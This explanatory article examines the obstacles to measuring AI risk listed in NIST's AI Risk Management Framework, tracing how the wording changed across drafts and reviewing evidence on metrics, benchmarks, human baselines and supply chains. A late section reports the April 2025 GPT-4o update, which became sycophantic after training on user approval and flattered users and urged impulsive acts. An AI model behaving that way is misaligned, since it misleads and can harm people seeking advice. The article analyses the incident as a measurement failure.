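# The obstacles to measuring AI risk named in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

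## What does NIST say about measuring AI risk, and where did the wording come from?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Department of Commerce) to produce such a guide. The framework covers every sector and every kind of use. NIST wrote it for "AI actors", the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's term for people and organisations with an active part in an AI system's life, such as building, testing, deploying or operating it. Organisations may use all of the framework or only the parts that suit their resources.

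NIST groups most of its advice under four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and culture that an organisation needs to manage risk. In Map, the organisation sets out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could help or harm, then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. In Measure, it analyses, tests and monitors the risks identified in Map, using numbers or qualitative judgement. In Manage, it uses those measurements to monitor risks and deal with them.

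An organisation that completes the Measure function should have "objective, repeatable, or scalable" testing and documented metrics, which are defined quantities that represent some property of a system, such as its error rate. But near the front of the same document, NIST spends about a page and a half on reasons why AI risk is hard to measure, and it acknowledges under Measure that organisations may need to develop new types of measurement.

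NIST defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. The wording is adapted from ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, and from a circular of the US Office of Management and Budget. The consequences can be good as well as bad, and the definition includes no formula for combining them with likelihood. For example, to measure the risk that a tool for screening job applications will reject qualified people, an employer has to estimate how often it will do so and how much harm each wrong rejection causes. A poor estimate of either makes the measurement of the risk poor too.

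### The seven obstacles

The passage on measurement is Section 1.2.1 in the PDF of the framework, and the same text is numbered 1.1.1 in the web version, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023). Measurement is the first of four "challenges for AI risk management". The other three are risk tolerance (how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its aims), the ranking of risks, and the place of AI within an organisation's wider risk management.

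NIST first says that risks are difficult to measure when people have not defined or understood them well. It adds that an organisation's inability to measure a risk properly does not imply that the system poses either a high or a low risk. It then lists seven obstacles, introducing them with the word "some", so it does not present the list as complete.

1. Third-party software, hardware and data. An organisation that takes components from another may measure risk differently from its supplier, or may never learn how the supplier measured it. Risk can also arise from the way customers build a component into their own products.
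2. Emergent risks. Some risks appear only as a system develops or as people use it. NIST encourages organisations to identify and track them, and to consider ways of measuring them.
3. Reliable metrics. There is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness across different uses of AI, and the metrics that do exist can mislead.
4. Stages of the lifecycle. A measurement early in a system's life may give a different result from a later one, because some risks lie dormant and grow as the system changes. The developer who builds a model and the deployer who puts it to a particular use may also see its risks differently.
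5. Real-world settings. Laboratory tests can teach an organisation a good deal before launch, but the risks it finds there may differ from the ones that emerge in operation.
6. Inscrutability. This is NIST's word for systems that are hard to assess because their workings are opaque, because someone documented or disclosed too little about them, or because they are inherently uncertain.
7. Human baseline. Where a system is supposed to assist or replace people, an assessor needs some measurement of human performance for comparison. A systematic comparison is difficult, since AI systems carry out different tasks from people and go about them differently.

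These items are uneven. The second is more a recommendation than an obstacle, and the third runs to two paragraphs and includes a separate point about harm to different groups. The drafts partly explain this unevenness.

### From three paragraphs to seven headings

According to NIST's *AI RMF Development* page (2021, since updated), the agency began with a request for information in July 2021 and a concept paper that December. It published two full drafts in 2022, each with a workshop and a round of written comments, and released the framework on January 26, 2023. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page in NIST's online resource centre.

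NIST released the first draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* on March 17, 2022. Section 4.2.1 of that draft covers measurement in three short paragraphs. Section 3.2.1 of the second draft, released on August 18, has seven paragraphs on the subject, most of them a sentence or two long. NIST added the headings in January 2023.

| Topic | March 2022 | August 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
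| Third-party components | One sentence | Adds mismatched or undisclosed metrics | Adds risk from the way customers use a component |
| Emergent risks | Absent | One sentence | Same advice, new opening |
| Reliable metrics | Absent | Absent | New item |
| Harm that differs between groups | One sentence | One sentence | Part of the item on metrics |
| Lifecycle stages | Present | Shorter | Adds the views of developers and deployers |
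| Laboratory and real world | Absent | One sentence | Adds that laboratory tests have value |
| Inscrutability | Present | Present | Present |
| Human baseline | Absent | Absent | New item |
| Caveat on unmeasured risk | Absent | Absent | New sentence |

NIST also changed its definition of risk between March and August. In March it defined risk as a measure of how far a potential event negatively influences an entity, though it already noted that the impacts of AI can be positive. The August definition, which NIST kept in the final text, centered on the likelihood and size of an event's consequences, whether good or bad.

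Several of the later edits were small changes that made the language milder, which suits a voluntary framework. In August NIST had written that anyone measuring effects on a population "should consider" that harms fall differently on different groups. By January it had written instead that such approaches "work best if" they recognise this, though it also added that the people harmed are not always the system's users. NIST also changed a "lack of" explainability to "limited" explainability, acknowledging that some AI systems can be partly explained.

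NIST made a stronger statement about measurement in the overview of the August draft. It wrote that no one fully knows a useful mathematical representation of the data interactions behind an AI system's behaviour, so current methods for measuring risk are "inadequate". Chris McClean, who annotated the draft for the consultancy Avanade, objected that the point was convoluted and probably irrelevant, because risk management by definition means making decisions about an unknowable future. The executive summary of the final version omits this statement. Section 1.2.1 makes the more modest claim that experts have not agreed on methods, which allows that some existing methods may work.

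### Passages that match the public comments

NIST published the comments on its drafts online, so anyone can compare them with the final text. In the executive summary, NIST credits the consultation as a whole but does not link passages to commenters. The evidence that NIST borrowed a particular passage therefore comes from dates and similar wording, and it is much stronger for some passages than for others.

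A sentence in NIST's August draft began "Organizations will want to identify and track emergent risks". In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), five researchers, including Anthony Barrett and Dan Hendrycks, said this might not be accurate. They proposed saying instead that organisations' risk management efforts "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks", and the final text uses that clause word for word. The edit replaced a guess about what organisations want with a claim about what would help them. Neither version explains why emergent risks are hard to measure, so the item reads as advice even though it appears in a list of difficulties.

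Two further passages closely resemble parts of a letter from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include hardware, software and semiconductor companies. ITI asked for a sentence on the "current lack of industry consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". The item on reliable metrics opens with those words, but NIST dropped "industry", so the sentence describes a lack of consensus among everyone who works on the problem, not just among companies. NIST also extended the point from measuring risk to measuring trustworthiness.

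The other passage is the caveat that being unable to measure AI risks does not imply that a system poses "either a high or low risk". ITI had asked NIST to say that it does not imply "high or infinite risk", arguing that missing data should not justify halting all use or development of a technology. ITI's wording protects developers from the inference that an unmeasured system must be dangerous. NIST's wording also rules out the inference that a system must be safe because nobody has measured any danger in it. ITI acknowledged in the same paragraph of its letter that the limits of measurement could lead people to overlook some harms. It also asked for guidance on reasonable steps to take when a risk cannot be measured, but Section 1.2.1 contains none.

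The warnings about misleading metrics resemble those in an email from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with academic and civil-society groups. The email, *Comments for 2nd draft of the NIST AI RMF* (Custis, 2022), asked for a caution about oversimplification and cited research on impact assessment, child welfare and journalism. It refers to metrics that institutions adapt to their own needs, that erase "critical nuance", that workers learn to game and that people respond to in unexpected ways. NIST included all four ideas in the final item, along with the exact phrase "critical nuance", but left out the cases behind them.

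One response to the August draft contained most of a sentence that NIST later printed in its passage on developers and deployers, including the example of a developer who makes pre-trained models available. The respondent's version ended by making the deployer responsible for making a trustworthy system for the use in question. NIST changed the ending so that all the AI actors involved share that responsibility. The change was substantive because the proposed ending would have let the developer of a general-purpose model pass the responsibility on to its customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), a business lobby, had asked NIST in late September to acknowledge explicitly that developers, deployers and users share responsibility for managing risk, but the idea was common enough that NIST may have taken it from elsewhere.

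The Chamber's letter is also the most likely source of the item on human baselines. In it, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged NIST to discuss a "human-baseline approach", which would judge AI against the human systems it replaces rather than against vague risks without context. The Chamber feared that omitting this comparison could limit the adoption of AI. The two texts share a term and an idea but no full sentence, so this link is weaker than the ones to UC Berkeley and ITI. NIST also used the idea differently. The Chamber had presented the human baseline as a fairer test for AI, while Section 1.2.1 describes it as a requirement of risk management that organisations will find hard to construct.

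McClean's notes may also have had a small effect on the wording. Beside the August draft's paragraph on third parties, he suggested clarifying that the "metrics and methodologies" were risk metrics, and the final text says "risk metrics". He also thought it odd to begin a discussion of measurement with suppliers, which he considered a minor source of difficulty, but NIST kept third parties at the top and gave them more space.

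Industry groups are the most likely source of the caveat and the human baseline, the two additions that bear most directly on whether an organisation may go ahead with a system it cannot fully assess. NIST took up both topics but changed their slant.

### The revision under way

In a notice above the web copy of its *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST explains that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, instructed it to revise version 1.0 of the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those terms appears in Section 1.2.1, which covers risk measurement. The instruction applies more obviously to other parts of the framework, such as the Govern category on workforce diversity and inclusion. The closest passage in Section 1.2.1 is the advice that harms may affect groups differently, and NIST has not announced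 whether it will keep that advice.

NIST's main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, described the revision as ongoing in June 2026, and the NIST resource centre still did in late August. Some vendors' websites refer to a published "AI RMF 2.0", but the version that NIST offers for download is 1.0. The new text may not be numbered 2.0, because under the framework's numbering rules NIST changes the first digit only for a major revision, and a minor one would produce version 1.1. Separately from the 2025 instruction, NIST had already committed to a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028.

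NIST has been adding companion documents, called profiles, that apply the framework to particular technologies or settings. It released a profile on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

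## Why is there no agreed way to measure AI risk?

Three of NIST's seven obstacles concern measurement itself: the lack of reliable metrics, the missing human baseline and inscrutability. They would remain even if a single organisation built a system, tested it and used it in one place. Nobody can observe unfairness or danger directly, so an evaluator has to choose a definition, design a test that fits it and turn the results into a score. Competent evaluators can disagree at each step.

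### From a concept to a score

The employer in the earlier example might want to know whether its tool for screening job applications is unfair. NIST's *Metrology Center*, an online catalogue of metrics and test methods, includes several definitions of fairness. Conditional statistical parity requires that applicants who share certain chosen features have the same chance of success, whichever group they belong to. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about an applicant stay the same in an imagined world where that person belongs to a different group.

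The same tool can satisfy one definition and violate the other. Suppose it marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and women in the applicant pool have more gaps because more of them have taken time off to raise children. If the tool treats a man and a woman with equal gaps equally, it satisfies conditional statistical parity, with gaps as the chosen feature. It may still fail counterfactual fairness, because the woman might have had no gap if she had been a man. More data will not settle which definition is right, because people disagree about what fairness requires.

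Next, the employer needs test cases with known answers. The easiest to find are past applications and the recruiters' decisions on them, but testing against those decisions measures agreement with the recruiters, who may have been unfair. The employer also has to decide how to score the results, for example whether rejecting a qualified applicant counts the same as accepting an unqualified one.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users claim it measures. An employer who reports a hiring tool's agreement with past recruiters as "fairness" has a problem with construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement under the same conditions gives the same result. The measurement is less reliable if, for example, the tool runs on a language model that grades the same application differently from one run to the next. A reliable measurement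 can still be invalid. The tool might match the past recruiters' decisions 96% of the time on every run and still be unfair.

Danger is no easier to measure. The Metrology Center lists "compliance rate", the percentage of prompts that a model complies with, as a metric for safety evaluation. A low rate is reassuring if the prompts ask for help with a poison, but if they ask about chemistry homework, it means the model is refusing harmless requests. Even when the prompts are dangerous, the rate measures only how often the model agrees to help, not whether its help would work.

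Evaluators can check construct validity indirectly with two ideas from psychology, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to AI. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and those results should agree more closely with one another than with results from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If three fairness tests rank models in the same order as a general knowledge test, all of them may be measuring general competence. The check requires several independent tests of the same concept.

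### Evidence from 445 benchmarks

Many evaluators do not state what they are testing before they test it. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) attributes much of the field's lack of rigour to this omission. It finds the problem both in automated tests and in red teaming, where people try to make a system misbehave.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for such weaknesses in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used keyword searches, screening by a language model and manual checks to select 445, each presenting a new or substantially modified benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers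 and supported its claims.

| Step | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Definition | 78.2% of papers gave one, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Test | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks; 12.3% took all their items from readily available data, and another 27.0% took some |
| Score | 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match; 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty |
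| Claim | 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity; 32.4% compared models with a human baseline |

Most of these benchmarks test ability, so they are only indirectly relevant to measuring risk. The 8.1% that test alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people intend) are the most relevant, but they often target concepts with disputed definitions, such as "harmlessness". The review also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

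The percentages in the table are approximate because reviewers did not always agree when judging validity. Pairs of reviewers assessed a random sample of 46 papers and reached an average kappa of 0.524, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would correspond to giving the same answer about 76% of the time.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a well-known benchmark meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It gives models grade-school word problems and scores them by the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. They judge it generally valid for school maths but want more clarity when people treat the result as evidence of "logical reasoning". A model also gets the same mark whether it remembers an answer or works it out. Models have done significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably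 because the original questions, or close copies, were in their training data.

### What a single number can hide

An average can mislead even when the definition and the test are sound. Suppose the screening tool assesses 1,000 applicants, 900 from one group and 100 from another. It errs on 2% of the larger group (18 people) and 20% of the smaller group (20 people), for an overall error rate of 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%. That figure does not show that members of the smaller group are ten times as likely to get a wrong decision, or that they receive more than half of the wrong decisions.

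The overall rate is also a poor target. If a developer changes the tool so that it makes 9 errors in the larger group and 25 in the smaller one, the rate falls to 3.4%, even though the smaller group is worse off. Splitting the results by group exposes the problem but makes each figure less certain. The 95% confidence interval around an error rate of 20% is about 13% to 29% with 100 people and about 8% to 42% with 20, so an employer with several small groups may struggle to tell a real disparity from chance.

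People also change their behaviour once a metric affects them. In the email behind NIST's warnings about misleading metrics, Custis cited three pieces of research on this. In one, Moss and colleagues noted that institutions may adapt "impacts" to their own bureaucratic needs when turning them into metrics, and so miss or distort real harms. In another, Saxena and colleagues studied child welfare algorithms that track cases by a single metric. Caseworkers struggled to get these systems to allocate resources as they thought right, which gave them a reason to game the metric.

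A caseworker may do this for unselfish reasons, entering whatever data will get help for a family they believe needs it. But the records then no longer describe the family accurately, and an evaluator who uses them to assess the algorithm gets misleading results. Christin's research on journalism also found that people responded to metrics in unexpected ways that depended on where they worked. The same metric may therefore distort behaviour differently in two offices, and a trial in one may not predict what happens in the other.

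AI developers have similar incentives when a good score helps them sell a model or satisfy a regulator. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies relying on benchmarks for regulatory compliance disclose how difficult the questions are, whether anyone has checked if they leaked into training data, and when the benchmark was last substantively updated. Companies would also disclose the credentials and pay of the people who wrote the hardest questions. The paper concedes that disclosure would not end strategic design, but it would allow outsiders to challenge it.

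It does not ask companies to publish the live questions, since these can end up in training data. NIST is guarding against the same problem in AITE, a test programme that keeps its data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping questions secret makes it harder for models to memorise them, but also harder for outsiders to check whether they measure the right thing.

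### Compared with whom?

Whether 3.8% is a high error rate depends partly on how well recruiters do the same job. If they make errors on 5% of applicants in both groups, they get 45 people wrong in the larger group and 5 in the smaller. The tool then makes fewer errors overall (38 against 50) but four times as many in the smaller group (20 against 5). The human baseline therefore needs to be broken down by group, as the tool's error rate is.

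Even evaluators who provide a human baseline often say little about how they obtained it. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit for participants and one gave the screen resolution, although both can affect how well people read an image. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found widespread flaws in human baselines, including small or convenient samples, different test items for people and models, and unreported uncertainty. Researchers often recruit whoever is easy to reach, such as graduate students or collaborators, so "human-level" may mean the level of a few highly educated people.

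Researchers also disagree about which people to compare AI with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), give the example of comparing a diagnostic tool with expert physicians. No single baseline can serve every use, because a representative sample suits a question about AI and people in general, while an employer deciding whether to replace its recruiters needs to know how those recruiters perform.

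Better reporting may be more realistic than a universal baseline. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers who use a human baseline state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers without one have to explain why it would be inappropriate or infeasible, and provide another point of reference.

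NIST's remark that AI systems go about tasks differently from people has since gained some support. *New Report* summarises NIST's analysis of the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. One was GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that their writers had labelled by difficulty. The labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. People and models may find different questions difficult, though NIST notes that the labels could also be wrong about how hard the questions are for people. If the difference is real, a person and a model can get the same score despite having quite different weaknesses.

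### Measuring a system without looking inside it

NIST's August 2022 draft attributed "inadequate" risk measurement to gaps in the mathematical understanding of AI systems. Danks and Meier-Hellstern (2022) objected in *Response to the Second Draft*, written on behalf of two computing research bodies, CRA-Industry and the Computing Community Consortium. They called the statement misleading because it implied that measuring risk requires understanding a model's inner workings. Evaluators can also test a system by giving it inputs, including ones designed to make it fail, and examining its outputs.

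The objection is sound, but it applies less to the final text, which lists opacity as one difficulty among several. Input/output testing can show a good deal about an opaque system. One harmful output proves that a failure is possible, and a large random sample gives an estimate of how often failures occur. If a system gets through 3,000 independent test cases with no failures, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of tests.)

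A failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000 allows up to 1,000 failures a day in a service used a million times daily. Estimating that rate from test cases assumes that they resemble real ones. Adversarial testers deliberately choose unusual inputs, so they tend to find failures faster, but their results don't show how often those failures would happen in ordinary use. Neither method can prove that no dangerous input exists.

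A system's outputs also don't show why it behaved as it did. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, might show whether a correct answer came from memory or reasoning, or whether a screening tool relied on an applicant's sex. Keller and colleagues ask how and when evaluators can get more reliable measurements from a model's reasoning and hidden activations (the values it computes while producing an answer) than from outputs alone. CAISI thus treats the benefit as plausible but not yet worked out.

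Metrics based on a system's internal workings also have the problem of construct validity. One interpretability metric in the Metrology Center is the number of rules in a decision set, a list of rules that represents how a system decides. A screening tool with three rules would be easy to read, but it could still discriminate by age if one of those rules was to reject everyone over 50.

Poor documentation is easier to fix. Danks and Meier-Hellstern recommended data cards, which describe a system's training data, and model cards, short documents on its design, intended uses and test results. These help only if developers fill them in properly. According to *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, model cards can cover what developers tested thoroughly but describe the testing methods only vaguely. Inherent uncertainty, the remaining cause of inscrutability on NIST's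 list, would persist even with perfect documentation and interpretability. For example, the employer will never find out how most of the people it rejected would have done in the job.

### NIST's own work on the problem

CAISI's post is the clearest evidence that NIST still regards how to measure AI risk as unsettled. It cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, so it appeared at least two and a half years after Section 1.2.1. In the post, Keller and colleagues list construct validity, uncertainty and baselines among the open questions of AI measurement. They write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", and that some presentations of results omit error bars.

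The Metrology Center catalogues metrics for organisations to consult, but NIST says that including a metric does not mean endorsing it or judging it suitable. Anyone can propose a metric through a public review process. The catalogue also shows how little agreement there is on terms. It has two entries for "attack success rate", so two suppliers could both report a rate of 5% but be measuring unrelated things. The privacy entry defines it as how often an attacker correctly links a person to an identity or sensitive attribute, and the security entry defines it as the percentage of adversarial inputs that a system misclassifies.

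The page places the Metrology Center within the "SI Resource Center (AIRC)", a name that replaces "AI" with "SI" but keeps the old initials. The likely reason for the change is an executive order of September 29, 2026. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI", but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST updated its general page on AI the next day, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence*.

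NIST has made its most definite progress on uncertainty. Its report NIST AI 800-3, released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. If a model gets 160 of 200 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is 80%. If those questions are a random sample of a larger population, the estimate of its generalized accuracy is also 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer who relies on a ranking could be choosing between models that perform about equally well.

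NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that can estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. The method often gives narrower margins of error but requires more assumptions. It can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, which an average score doesn't show. The tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the tables, they answered the same question more consistently, but their performance varied more from one question to another. A user could avoid the difficult kinds of table, but would find it harder to work around a model that gives different verdicts on the same argument.

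These methods improve reliability far more than construct validity. A precise estimate of accuracy on all questions like those in a fairness benchmark is not evidence that the benchmark measures fairness. The problem of handling uncertainty is not fully solved either. In ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation that combines several types of data, NIST was still developing ways to carry measurement uncertainty through its calculations.

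The draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, deals more directly with what to measure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. The draft covers defining an evaluation's objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and says such tests cannot meet every objective. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to construct evaluations or interpret their results. Governments seem closer to agreeing on how to run a test than on what its results mean.

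NIST has begun work on baselines for cases where AI assists people rather than replacing them. The useful comparison in these cases is between people with the AI and people without it, and evaluators call the difference "uplift". NIST released a draft on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24, with comments open until February 22.

NIST may no longer be looking for one agreed method. In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced a report on TEVV-Athlon, an evaluation framework that organisations can customise. NIST's reason was that requirements and methods vary so much between applications. A hospital and an employer could each choose measures that fit their own risks, but a regulator would have no common scale for comparing them.

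## Why can a risk look different to the developer, the deployer and the people affected?

Many organisations use AI that somebody else built, and the builder's tests may not cover what the user needs to know. Three of the obstacles NIST names concern this problem: third-party components, the stages of a system's life cycle, and the difference between laboratory and real-world settings. In each case, one party lacks information that another has, or that nobody has yet collected.

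### From the model to the patient

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that uses a language model to summarise meetings, including consultations between doctors and patients. Suppose one company develops the model, a software company builds the program around it, and a clinic buys the program for its doctors.

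The developer can inspect the training data and test the model on thousands of documents, but it may not know that anyone will use the model for medical notes. NIST acknowledges that developers often lack information about how people may use their systems. The software company can test the whole program, including its standing instructions to the model and any documents the program looks up. But the company usually can't see the training data, so it may not know whether the model learned from outdated textbooks or medical fiction, two of Sheh and Geappen's examples.

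The clinic has real consultations and doctors who can spot mistakes, but it may not know which model the program uses or how it was tested. The patient knows what was said in the room but may never see the summary. If the program invents a test result, the patient may be harmed months later when another doctor relies on the record, perhaps without anyone tracing the harm to the summary.

Even when one party passes on accurate information, it can mislead another. Suppose the developer reports that 1% of the sentences in the model's summaries contain an invented claim. The clinic wants to know what share of the summaries contain one. If each summary has 30 sentences and the errors are independent, the share is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the errors cluster in a few summaries, the share is lower. The clinic cannot tell from the developer's figure which is the case.

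Food manufacturers record the batch number of each ingredient, so they can trace contamination and recall only the affected products. Sheh and Geappen propose listing everyone who supplies an AI system's data, models, programs and infrastructure, as a first step towards something similar for AI. The list doesn't measure risks, but the clinic can use it to see whom to ask. It might also reveal AI that the clinic didn't know it had. In one of their examples, a tablet update adds AI text prediction to the keyboard that staff use for patient records.

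Sheh and Geappen criticise the AI RMF for focusing mainly on one organisation using one system and mentioning supply chains only in passing. This criticism is slightly unfair to the section on measurement, where NIST begins with third parties and asks everyone involved to manage the risks of what they develop, deploy or use as a component. But NIST does not explain there what a supplier should pass on, or how a buyer should combine measurements from several suppliers.

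McClean, the Avanade reviewer who considered suppliers a minor source of difficulty, also argued in his notes on NIST's August 2022 draft that the passage confused the risk of working with partners who use different metrics with the difficulty of estimating how likely and how harmful an AI failure would be. Mismatched metrics may be a minor problem for a company that trains and runs its own model, but they are a major one for the clinic, which cannot repeat the developer's tests. McClean was writing before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which it became much more common to build products on another company's general-purpose model.

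ITI, the trade association, argued that the definitions in NIST's draft implied more control than the developer of a general-purpose system has, since much of how people use such a system "falls to the deployer". The developer in the example has no say in which patients the clinic sees, but it does decide how the model behaves and which uses its terms allow. If the deployer has to assess the remaining risks, it needs to know what the developer has already found.

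### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 transparency indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
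|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered during development | 9 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

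A clinic choosing among these models could compare published capability results for nearly all of them, but risk test results for only four (those of AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability results help to sell a model, while publishing its risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new, the researchers made others stricter and the set of companies changed. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it used for training, but did not in 2025.

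Business customers may be able to get more information from developers. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues think this is because a business that builds on a model takes on some of the model's risk and so demands more information. Four companies are too few to show that the pattern holds generally, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

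Developers also learn too little from deployers. No company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, and IBM and Writer reported that they lack important information from deployers about the amount and type of use. The index gives a company credit for disclosing that it lacks this information if it names the party that has it, so a high score for usage data doesn't always mean that the developer knows how people use its model.

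### A model that changed after launch

A measurement can also go out of date. In its comments on the August draft, ITI pointed out that NIST used "deployment" for the whole period after a system's release. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 divides that period into initial release, operation and monitoring, re-evaluation, and retirement. ITI argued that the risks differ at each stage.

Developers now often change models that are already in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch in ChatGPT. A business that tests one version may later be using another without realising it. Six of the 13 companies in the transparency index, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions.

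OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model was calling people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

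Before release, the new version scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, including those on behaviour. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required for launch measured it.

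Willison (2025), a commentator, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts. OpenAI also concluded that it should have paid more attention to the experts. Although the A/B tests involved real users, they were unlikely to expose the problem, because they used the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added as a training signal. OpenAI believes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval.

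OpenAI's early explanation also shows why testing the parts of a system separately may not be enough. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI wrote that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery matters more to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone fixing a spreadsheet. The risk from a given level of sycophancy can therefore grow even if the model stays the same, which is the sort of dormant risk NIST had in mind.

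OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let interested users try some updates early, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. Neither of its posts gives the rate of sycophantic answers before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was.

### Why a tool can do worse in use than in tests

A tool's results can differ between the laboratory and the clinic even if it works equally well in both. Suppose a tool that warns doctors of a dangerous infection catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. The developer tests it on 1,000 records, half of them from infected patients, because it is hard to measure the share of true cases the tool catches when the test set contains few of them. In the clinic, only 2% of patients have the infection.

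| Per 1,000 patients | Developer's test | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 500 | 20 |
| Not infected | 500 | 980 |
| Correct alarms | 400 | 16 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 89% | 14% |

In general, the share of alarms that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of patients with the infection, *s* is the share of those patients the tool catches, and *f* is the share of other patients it wrongly flags. The developer's figure of 89% is correct for its own test set but very misleading for the clinic, where six out of seven alarms are wrong, so doctors may start to ignore them.

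The developer can avoid this problem by publishing *s* and *f*, so that the clinic can use its own value of *p*. That works only if *s* and *f* are the same in the clinic as in the test records. They may differ if, for example, the records came from severe cases and the clinic sees mostly early, mild ones.

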